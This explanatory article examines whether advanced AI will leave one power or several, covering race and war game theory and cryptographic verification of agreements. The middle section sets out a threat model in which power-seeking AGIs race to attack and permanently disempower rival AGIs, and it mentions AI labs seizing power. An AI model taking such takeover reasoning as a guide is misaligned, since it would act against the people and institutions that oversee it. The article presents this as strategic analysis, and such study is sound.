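# Multipolar AI Worlds: Stability Among Several Advanced AI Powers and the Role of Cryptography

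## What is a multipolar AI world, and why does cryptography come into it?

In a multipolar AI world, several states, companies or AI systems hold advanced artificial intelligence of roughly equal strength, and none can dominate the rest, as one could in a unipolar world. The terms come from international relations, where a "pole" is a great power. Scholars in that field would call a world with two powers bipolar, as in the Cold War, but writers on AI usually count two as multipolar as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that far exceed people at nearly every intellectual task, did much to bring the distinction into discussions of AI. Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and of proving things about data, matters here because powers that cannot overrule one another have to make agreements while protecting some of their most valuable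 secrets.

### One power or several

Bostrom calls the single power a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The agency could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight.

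In one of Bostrom's examples, the world becomes a singleton without anyone ruling it. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favour other followers, and compliance is easy to monitor and enforce. Once enough agents have adopted the code, the rest benefit from joining, and it can spread to everyone. If the code also governs enough of their behaviour, the whole world acts like a single agent, which Bostrom counts as a singleton. On this definition, rivals who bound themselves tightly enough by treaty would no longer live in a multipolar world. An agreement on a few matters, such as a limit on training the largest AI models, would be far too narrow to have that effect.

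*Superintelligence* defines a multipolar scenario loosely, as any situation in which no single agent takes over the world. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, such a scenario could arise by itself or because people aim for it on safety grounds, and analysing it requires knowing how the powers will respond to one another as well as what each wants and can do. With a single ruler, or singleton, it is enough to know the ruler's aims and abilities. The book's definition includes a world in which one clear leader cannot quite defeat the rest, as well as the narrower case of rough equality, in which nobody can simply impose terms.

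An AI power is whoever controls frontier AI. It may be a state, a company or an AI system acting on its own behalf, and authors often mean only one of these. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* focuses on nations. In one scenario, a nuclear-armed state secretly develops superintelligence well before other countries and becomes the hegemon. *The Polarity Problem* treats the AI systems themselves as the powers. It compares a world where one artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI at least as capable as a person at most intellectual work) defeats all others with one where a large population of AGIs compete and coordinate.

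Whether the powers are companies, states or AI systems affects how they can make agreements. Two companies in the same country can sign a contract and go to court over it. Two nuclear-armed states have no court that could make either of them comply. Two AI systems might be able to read each other's program code before they agree, which neither companies nor states can do. One kind of power can also control another, as when a state commands a company that runs AI systems. A world with five rival AI companies under one dominant government is therefore multipolar if one counts companies and unipolar if one counts states.

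The number of actors also matters. At one extreme is an AI oligopoly, in which a handful of powers each watch all the others. At the other is a fully diluted world of millions or billions of AI systems, none of which makes much difference alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suits the oligopoly. Economics and evolutionary biology suit the diluted world better, because the outcome there depends on which types of agent prosper and multiply. Arms-control treaties are an option only in the oligopoly, since a billion parties cannot negotiate one.

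### What would let one power win

*Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may require much more than the ability to destroy it, perhaps even immunity to any present or future attack by others. The holder would have to impose its will on nuclear-armed rivals and be able to keep doing so.

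In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post from the reading group, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had used its first few atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Neither claim can be tested, but the second reader makes a fair case that a monopoly on the best weapon doesn't necessarily give its owner a decisive advantage.

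In the usual account, an AI power could get that far ahead through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. How much the lead grows depends largely on how long each cycle takes compared with the lag between the leader and its nearest follower. If a cycle is much shorter than the lag, a lead of a few months can become enormous, but if it is longer, the follower will start its own cycle before the leader has got far.

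Much of a power's strength in AI comes from two assets, compute and model weights. Compute is the chips, and the time on them, needed to train and run AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), the report of a workshop in San Francisco, summarises two talks that show how differently these assets can be controlled. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, argued that governments can control AI hardware more feasibly than software, because hardware has a limited supply chain and software spreads easily. Keri Warr, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, described a way to protect weights by capping how fast data can leave the computing cluster. This makes theft slow because a large model's weights take up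 terabytes, and a small part of them is useless to a thief. For example, copying two terabytes takes under half an hour at 10 gigabits a second, but about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, which gives a security team some chance to notice.

### Why rivals get stuck

Suppose two equally strong AI powers, A and B, both know that careful development would be better for both than a race. Each can hold back or race. In each cell of the table, the first number shows how good the outcome is for A, and the second how good it is for B.

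| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. The outcome where both race is its Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable in that sense, but it isn't necessarily good for anyone.

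A bare promise to hold back does not help, because once B believes it, A still gains by breaking it. A binding promise is one that others can believe because breaking it is impossible or carries too large a penalty. The table shows how large that penalty must be. Suppose a power that races loses *p* points. Racing then yields 4 − *p* against a rival that holds back and 1 − *p* against a rival that races, while holding back yields 3 and 0. Racing is therefore worse in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. If the other side detects a breach only with probability *q*, the expected loss is *q* × *p*, which must exceed 1. With a penalty of 2 points, the other side must catch more than half of all breaches. Better detection can make up for a weaker penalty, and vice versa, but the agreement fails if either is zero.

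A singleton could supply both detection and penalties by force. Bostrom considers the ability to solve global coordination problems the one essential property that all possible singletons share. In a multipolar world, the rivals have to supply detection and penalties to one another. AI competition may not have the payoffs in the table, however. If racing is dangerous enough to the racer itself, the payoffs change, and the equilibrium may change too.

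### What cryptography supplies

The oldest use of cryptography is keeping messages secret. An end-to-end encrypted app such as Signal scrambles each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it, and the company that carries the message cannot read it.

Cryptography can also prove who sent what. Before a phone installs a software update, it checks a digital signature, a number that only the holder of the manufacturer's secret key could have computed from that exact update. If anyone alters a single character of the update, the check fails.

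A less familiar use of cryptography is to prove that somebody did something correctly. For example, a visitor's phone can prove to an adults-only website that the date of birth on a government-signed identity document is at least 18 years ago. The website can check the proof without seeing the date. These methods interest people who think about rival AI powers, because a power might similarly prove that it had kept to a limit without showing its work.

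The main weakness of all these services for arms control is that they work on data but cannot show whether it is true or complete. A signature proves which key signed a report, but the report may still be false. A proof can show that a calculation was done correctly on the numbers supplied, but those numbers may leave out an undeclared data centre. Something outside the mathematics, such as a tamper-resistant chip or an on-site inspector, has to ensure that the data matches reality.

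### How the two subjects met

Bostrom suggested in 2005 that wider use of cryptography might make it harder for a singleton to form if that singleton relied on strong central control. In this view, encryption protects many actors from a single dominant one. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit founded in 1986 to support early-stage technologies, has long hosted work on a further idea, that rivals could use cryptography to cooperate. According to the institute's overview of its work, its co-founder Christine Peterson presented a paper with Mark S. Miller and Allison Duettmann at a colloquium in Los Angeles in March 2017, on decentralised ways to reduce the risks of cyberattack, nanotechnology and AGI.

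A 2018 meeting on AGI and the great powers, especially the United States and China, brought together policy researchers, blockchain developers and people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. In the white paper that followed, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues warned that no coordination effort can realistically succeed if it ignores its own vulnerability to cyberattack. They were cautious about blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep synchronized so that nobody can quietly rewrite an entry. Smart contracts, which are agreements written as programs that execute automatically, are limited because it is hard to write a complete contract and hard to attach real-world consequences to it. The white paper argued that even if blockchains could not easily create enforceable obligations between nations, they might still provide a log of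 what each party had done under an agreement, and that log would be tamper-evident, meaning that any later change to it would show.

A further meeting in 2019 looked for concrete routes to cooperation. Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, a book by Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, makes the larger argument about how civilisation can cooperate and defend itself better, including once AI systems are among the players. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, opposes building a singleton even with good intentions. The chapter argues that if one side seemed about to take over the world with AI, others would have reason to destroy it first, even if AGI were impossible and people merely believed in it. It proposes fitting AI systems into something like the US Constitution, where institutions with conflicting ends hold one another in check. Cryptography would make the checking tolerable because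 a developer could evaluate its model on its own premises and share only the results, and outside reviewers could verify that the model met an agreed standard without learning its details. The chapter concedes that doing this on a large scale would for now be prohibitively expensive. Duettmann's (2024) introduction to a revised version of *Gaming the Future* extends the idea to defence, with many parties monitoring one another and cryptography protecting their privacy, but admits that such systems are hard to envision.

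Technical workshops followed. Miller hosted the first of them, Foresight Institute's *2022 Crypto, Security, AI Workshop*, and the report of the next, Foresight Institute's *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (2023), still described the intersection of cryptography, security and AI as nascent. On 14 and 15 May 2024 sixty experts met in San Francisco for the workshop at which Aguirre and Warr spoke. They had three questions to work on:

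- Which goals should come first in making a multipolar AGI scenario safe and beneficial?
- Can cryptography, security or neighbouring fields help to reach them?
- Do general obstacles in research and development, such as funding, data or coordination, stand in the way?

One working group proposed a platform where outsiders could test a model on private benchmarks without seeing its weights. Another considered war games that rivals could play under cryptographic protection. Both ideas were sketches from a two-day meeting. The meeting was also not neutral, since all four sponsors (Filecoin Foundation, Protocol Labs, Agoric and Subspace Network) work on blockchain technology and have an interest in decentralised solutions.

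The subject has since reached a wider audience. Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* continued the series in 2026. That May, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two AI safety research organisations, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers alongside a major computer security conference. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), they discussed how to generate evidence about the properties of AI systems from training through deployment.

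Rival AI powers with no authority above them can keep an agreement only if each can check what the others are doing and can make cheating leave the cheater worse off. But checking can expose the model weights, the training methods, and the number and location of the chips, which are what a rival would most like to steal or sabotage. An inspector who sees enough to confirm a limit on training may also see enough to copy the model, while a power that admits no inspectors keeps its secrets but has little with which to reassure the others. The rivals therefore need evidence that convinces a suspicious opponent without revealing anything more, and commitments that hold even when breaking them would be to a rival's advantage.

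## Will advanced AI leave one power or several?

Binding promises and ways to check on one another matter only if there are several powers. If the first power to build very advanced AI could defeat the others within weeks, it would have little reason to negotiate. Whether it could do so depends on how far ahead it is, what happens to that lead once AI systems take over the research, and whether better AI is enough to defeat a state with nuclear weapons.

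### A race between attack and defence

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out what they call the Lag-Attack-Defence model. It assumes that AGIs seek power, so the first of them has a reason to disable any other that might get in its way, and the second has a reason to protect itself. The model turns everything that matters into lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is acting autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
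- Lag time is the delay between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time is how long an AGI then needs to carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long it needs to put up a defence against such an attack.

Start the clock when the first AGI begins its takeoff. Its attack can come after takeoff time plus attack time. The second AGI starts later, so its defence is ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. A single power results if the attack comes first:

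takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out:

attack < lag + defence

This is surprising, since people have argued at length about whether takeoff would last days or decades. In the model, a slow takeoff doesn't help the second AGI, because its own takeoff is just as slow. The inequality also favours the attacker, because the defender survives only if it is quicker at defending than the leader is at attacking, by more than the lag.

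Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a normally distributed quantity. In their first example, the mean lag is 60, the mean attack time 6 and the mean defence time 3. They give no unit, so this section assumes days. Lag plus defence then exceeds attack by an average margin of 57 days. The standard deviations are 3, 1 and 1, so the standard deviation of the margin is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 days. The average margin is therefore about 17 standard deviations above zero, so the probability of a single power is close to 1.

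In the second example, the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 days and the defence time 3 days, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days. The average margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, so the probability that the margin is above zero is about 0.003.

Much of the confidence in both answers comes from the narrow spreads. If the standard deviation of the lag in the second example were 15 days instead of 3, the chance of a single power would rise from 0.3% to about 22%. Real uncertainty about the lag between two AI projects is surely wider than three days, so the examples are better as illustrations of the method than as forecasts.

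Someone who cannot put numbers on the three times can still rank them. In four of the six possible orders, either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time, so the first AGI must win. In the other two, the attack takes longest, and the outcome depends on the exact times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a person who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days. That person might give the first four orders a combined probability of 92%, and to be consistent must then give a single power a probability of at least 92%.

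In the model, slowing both attack and defence can also change the outcome. Suppose attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50, and the lag is 51. The attack just succeeds, since 100 is less than 50 plus 51. If a shortage of compute made both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attacker would need 150 days against the defender's 126, including the lag, and would fail. Speeding up both helps the leader unless it also shortens the lag. If better AI made both ten times faster and left the lag alone, the attacker would need 10 days against the defender's 56.

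### What the model leaves out

The simplest version of the model has two AGIs, and each knows which is ahead. The leader always attacks and the follower always defends, each as soon as it can. An attack succeeds if and only if no defence is in place. There is only one round, each side acts without knowing what the other has chosen, and bargaining is impossible.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four of these assumptions. An AGI that weighs costs and benefits will attack only if its chance of victory is high enough. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 40. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of victory is above one in six. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −150, the chance would have to be above four in five. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders almost always to attack unless failure carries a substantial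 penalty. Letting the follower attack too makes little difference, since the leader can usually strike first.

Uncertainty about who is ahead and a larger number of rivals matter more. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead must consider that a rival may strike while it prepares its own attack, which makes defence more attractive. An AGI with many rivals has to beat all of them to end up alone. If it had an independent 80% chance against each of five rivals, its chance of beating all five would be about 33%, and dividing its resources among the attacks would lower that further. Several closely matched projects, each unsure of its position, are therefore more likely to produce several powers than two projects that are far apart.

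Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think attack is quicker than defence, based on work on cybersecurity, but that work also gives a reason to doubt it. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, extra investment by the two sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. AI powers that feared for their survival would presumably spend heavily on defence, so the attacker's advantage at low investment may not apply to them.

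The result depends most on the assumption that a finished defence stops any attack, however much stronger the attacker is. Bostrom argued that the shape of a takeoff matters as well as its timing. In his example, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to a system that mainly improves itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then has superintelligence at month 12, while its follower reaches the self-improvement stage only at month 15. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree, because only the order of events matters in their model. But they concede that the shape would matter if the chance of a successful attack depended on how capable each side was. Such a dependence seems more realistic, at least for a long conflict, and it makes the growth of the lead as important as its length.

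### Whether a lead grows

The faster AI projects improve themselves, the larger the gap in capability that a given lead in time produces. Capability here could mean the amount of useful research a project's AI systems can do in a day. Suppose every project's capability doubles in the same fixed time, and the follower is three months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 8,000 times.

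Capability doubles at a steady rate only if returns to self-improvement are linear, so that a system twice as capable improves itself twice as fast. The follower then stays three months behind, and the ratio of the two systems' capabilities stays constant while the absolute gap grows.

With diminishing returns, a system twice as capable improves itself less than twice as fast, perhaps because the easy discoveries come first. The lead then shrinks in relative terms. If capability grew as the square of the time since each project started, a leader with a three-month head start would be 16 times as capable as the follower after four months, but only 1.3 times as capable after two years. With increasing returns, each doubling takes less time than the previous one, so the three-month lead amounts to more and more doublings and the leader pulls away.

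Nobody yet knows which of these will hold, because nobody has observed AI systems running the whole research process by themselves. Ordinary AI development suggests diminishing returns, since each further gain in a model's performance has tended to require multiplying the computing used. Physical limits also slow the cycle. Training a new model can take months, and building data centres and power stations takes longer. Changes to the software around a model are much quicker to make, but it is unclear how much they can achieve without a new model.

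Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a lead of months could become enormous. Their essay defends deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It responds to Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's gap formed while people still did the research with AI's help. Once AI systems do all of it, which they call an intelligence recursion, a state could expand its research effort enough to leave rivals far behind.

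Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has discussed what would follow if AI could do a decade's research in a year or in a month. A four-month lead would then be worth over three years of research at the old pace, or forty years at the faster of the two speeds. His comments illustrate how a gap of a few months could become large, but they are weaker evidence that such speeds are achievable. They show what a company hopes to do, and companies that are raising money have reasons to sound confident.

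There is also a tension in their position on timing. Another critic, David Abecassis, worries that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to interfere. But if it took two years of steady growth, a follower four months behind would remain a serious competitor throughout. A four-month lead could become overwhelming within those two years only if most of the progress came in a late burst, as in Bostrom's example. That could happen, but it requires increasing returns, for which there is so far little evidence.

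### How far apart the powers are in late 2026

The most capable public models come from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and are very close in capability. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index, in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). It scored 59 and was best on four of the nine. Its lead lasted at most three weeks. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61, one point above Carbon's score by then, but ranked third behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The newsletter post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* notes that Fable 5.2 ranks first on the index at maximum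 effort. One setting lower, the leading models are tied at 62.

Competition at this pace keeps the gaps between companies small, and a company that leads on one measure may not lead on another. On the website Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, lists Google first with 1527 points in the week to 22 November, followed by Meta with 1511 and Anthropic with 1506. No OpenAI model was in the top ten. The best Chinese model, from the company Moonshot, had 1488. With a 39-point difference, users who express a preference would choose Google's model over Moonshot's about 56% of the time. But users' preferences are a poor guide to military or scientific strength, and harder tests show a larger gap.

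A common way to measure that gap is to compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of how far China is behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. The lag measured on any one date therefore depends on how recently the follower released a model.

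The gap between open-weight and closed models is somewhat larger when averaged over a longer period. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the gap may have widened slightly.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar gap, about 4.4 months, from a September 2026 study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. The estimate is based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the study as partly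 advocacy for open models.

The choice of test can matter more than any of these differences. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train, deliberately or not, on material resembling a public test. If so, the private tests measure the gap more accurately, and some followers are further behind than headline figures indicate.

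Publishing weights narrows gaps, because it gives every state and company a model only months behind the best. But running such a model takes a lot of hardware. Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, needed at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The best open model that fits on a single chip is much weaker.

The gap between states is widest in compute. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal puts the American share of the world's AI computing performance at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%. The United States restricts chip exports to keep China behind, but Chinese companies still follow American ones within months. The gap could matter more once AI systems do the research, because a state with five times the compute could run about five times as many of them. For this reason Segal, who describes the present AI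 world as bipolar, thinks self-improving AI could put the leaders permanently out of reach of middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union.

All the figures on the gaps between models come from models that outsiders can test. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The Lag-Attack-Defence model depends on the lag between the best systems each side has, released or not. A company that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than any public ranking shows. On the public evidence, several companies are within weeks of one another and the two leading states are within months.

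### Whether a lead could defeat a nuclear-armed rival

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a state with sole access to superintelligence might overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. Superhuman AI scientists could design better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, and could keep producing new weapons faster than others could respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists similar weapons and adds electromagnetic pulses and advanced nuclear weapons. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, so this is only limited support. Neither essay shows that any of these weapons would neutralise a nuclear arsenal.

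A nuclear deterrent is unusually hard to defeat because only a small part of it has to survive. If a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, the attacker has only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. At 99% each, the chance rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one submarine survives with enough warheads to destroy many cities. The attacker would also have to deal with land-based missiles and bombers, and it could not rehearse the whole operation.

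Believers in decisive advantage can reasonably reply that the chances may not be independent. A new sensor that could detect submarines anywhere in the sea would expose all ten at once. An undetected flaw in the rival's command system might stop every launch order. In such a case, the attacker's chance against the whole fleet would be almost the same as its chance against one submarine. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether nuclear forces have a common weakness that a superintelligent system could find and exploit before the rival fixed it.

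In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, a nuclear arsenal is a defence completed decades ago, so the leader needs an attack that can overcome it. Many such attacks would require factories as well as designs. If a missile shield took five years to build, a follower four months behind would have equally good AI long before the shield was ready. The follower could also respond with decoys or extra warheads, which may be cheaper than interceptors. A cyberattack on command systems would need far less construction, so it is the more plausible route to a sudden victory.

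The leader might not have to fight. It could use its AI to grow much richer than its rivals and outbuild them over many years, or persuade them that resistance was hopeless. But both would take longer than a surprise attack, giving followers time to catch up unless self-improvement kept widening the gap. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that no fixed threshold gives victory to the first state that reaches it. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably not be disempowered, even if the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier.

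On present evidence, advanced AI is more likely to leave several nuclear-armed states than one. The lags between rivals are short, the returns to self-improvement look more likely to diminish than to increase, and nuclear arsenals are hard to disarm. Very fast recursive self-improvement could overturn the first two reasons. The case for several powers is weaker among companies and AI systems, because they have no nuclear weapons. One company could dominate the others while the number of powerful states stayed the same. Segal warns that a laboratory with superintelligence might seize power through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons. Foreign states' arsenals might not deter this.

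Governments will also have to act before anyone knows whether advanced AI will leave one power or several. The argument that IAPS examines rests on what China expects if the United States gets superintelligence alone, and that expectation could shape Chinese policy even if it is wrong. A state that thinks a rival may soon be able to disarm it has a reason to race or strike before then.

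## When do rival AI powers race, fight or hold back?

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could usually do better by agreeing on a division beforehand. Suppose two states each have an even chance of winning everything, but each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the total by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 50% − 10% = 40% of the total to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40%. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that essentially two things can make rational leaders miss such a deal. Each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or there may be a commitment problem, where one side will later be able and tempted to break the deal.

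### Why rivals cannot simply tell each other the truth

A state knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does. It could tell the rival, but it would get a better deal by exaggerating, so the rival has little reason to believe it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected some bluster, and the warning made little difference to them.

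A state can also weaken itself by telling the truth. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan could have corrected Russia's mistake only by explaining how it planned to win, which would have made winning less likely. A state whose AI has found a flaw in a rival's air defences has the same problem, because the rival will repair any flaw it learns about.

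AI strength is also harder to observe than tanks or missiles. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that satellite images give a fair idea of a data centre's computing power, but not of which algorithms it runs or what the resulting models can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

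Better information doesn't always favour peace, however. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain, which went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims. A state may attack because it has learned for certain that a rival is about to overtake it.

### Why a declining state might attack

The commitment problem can cause a war even if both sides know everything. Suppose two states split a prize worth 1 a year. Each values a payment next year at 0.9 of the same payment now, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the whole prize for good. One state is declining. It would win a war now with probability 0.5, but from next year its chance will be only 0.1, perhaps because its rival's AI has pulled ahead.

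War now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the declining state. War next year would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so from then on the declining state will have to accept any offer, even nothing. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, so it does better by attacking now.

Both states would prefer a different deal. If the declining state got the whole prize this year and a share *s* of it in every later year, peace would be worth 1 + 9*s* to it, which is at least 4 if *s* is at least a third. With *s* at a third, the rising state would keep two thirds of the later prize, which is worth 6 to it now, compared with 4 from war. But once the rising state is strong, it has no reason to keep giving up that share, and the declining state knows this, so the deal works only if something guarantees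 the later share.

These figures rest on Fearon's assumption that the rising state will take everything it can get. Powell assumes only that it will never accept less than it could gain by fighting. From next year, it could gain 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 out of 10 by fighting, which leaves up to 2 for the declining state. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining state, which is still less than 4. In general, Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting.

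The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning fell by 5 percentage points a year for eight years, instead of by 40 points at once. Next year it could still win with probability 0.45, so war would then be worth 3.5 to it, and its rival would have to offer it at least that much. Peace now could be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, so the declining state would have no reason to attack. This is why recursive self-improvement worries people who study war. If AI changed the balance of power within a year rather than over a decade, states might not have time to adjust.

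Even a sudden shift in power need not lead to war if fighting would do enough damage. In the original example, the declining state would prefer peace if war did it more than 4 in damage, or 40% of the prize's value. A nuclear war would surely do more than that. An attack that did the attacker less harm, such as sabotage, would be more tempting.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also expect an AI race to make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced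 chips.

An advantage to striking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose each of two equal states would have a 62% chance of winning if it attacked first, and would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. Each would then need at least 52% of the prize to accept peace, but they can't both get that much. Promises of future cooperation don't help, because the victim of a successful first strike may be unable to retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, and notes that even in July 1914 leaders did not think war inevitable for this reason. Smaller advantages are still dangerous because they leave fewer deals that both sides would keep.

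### Whether a shared danger stops a race

A power that fears falling behind can race instead of fighting, by developing AI faster and with fewer precautions. Unlike an ordinary arms race, this one could ruin the winner as well as the loser if AI escapes human control. Game theorists disagree about whether this risk makes rivals hold back.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, several teams each choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. Adding teams can make disaster more likely, especially when risk-taking affects who wins more than skill does. More surprisingly, letting teams know each other's progress can also make disaster more likely, because a team that learns a rival is just ahead or just behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

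In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a power whose rival holds back would, in their view, do better to hold back too, because a race raises the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI. Suppose that holding back together is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. Each side then does best by matching the other. With these numbers, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

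Fearon doubts that two states would have much trouble with this kind of problem, because they could solve it by talking. That is encouraging if Katzke and Futerman are right about the payoffs. But a state that cannot tell whether its rival sees a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma has less reason to believe what the rival says.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when each kind of situation arises. Their model has two states, which can race or pause. A state that races is faster but accepts a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both, while a state that pauses brings the risk to zero. Four other quantities matter:

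- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1.
- The uncertainty, *σ*, determines how easily the state that is behind can still win.

Four "worlds" can result. In Preemption, *C* is low and both states race. In Safe Harmony, *C* is high enough that both pause. In Trust, each state does what it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

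For two evenly matched states, the equations in the model give these thresholds:

| | *C* needed for a mutual pause to be stable | *C* needed for a state to pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
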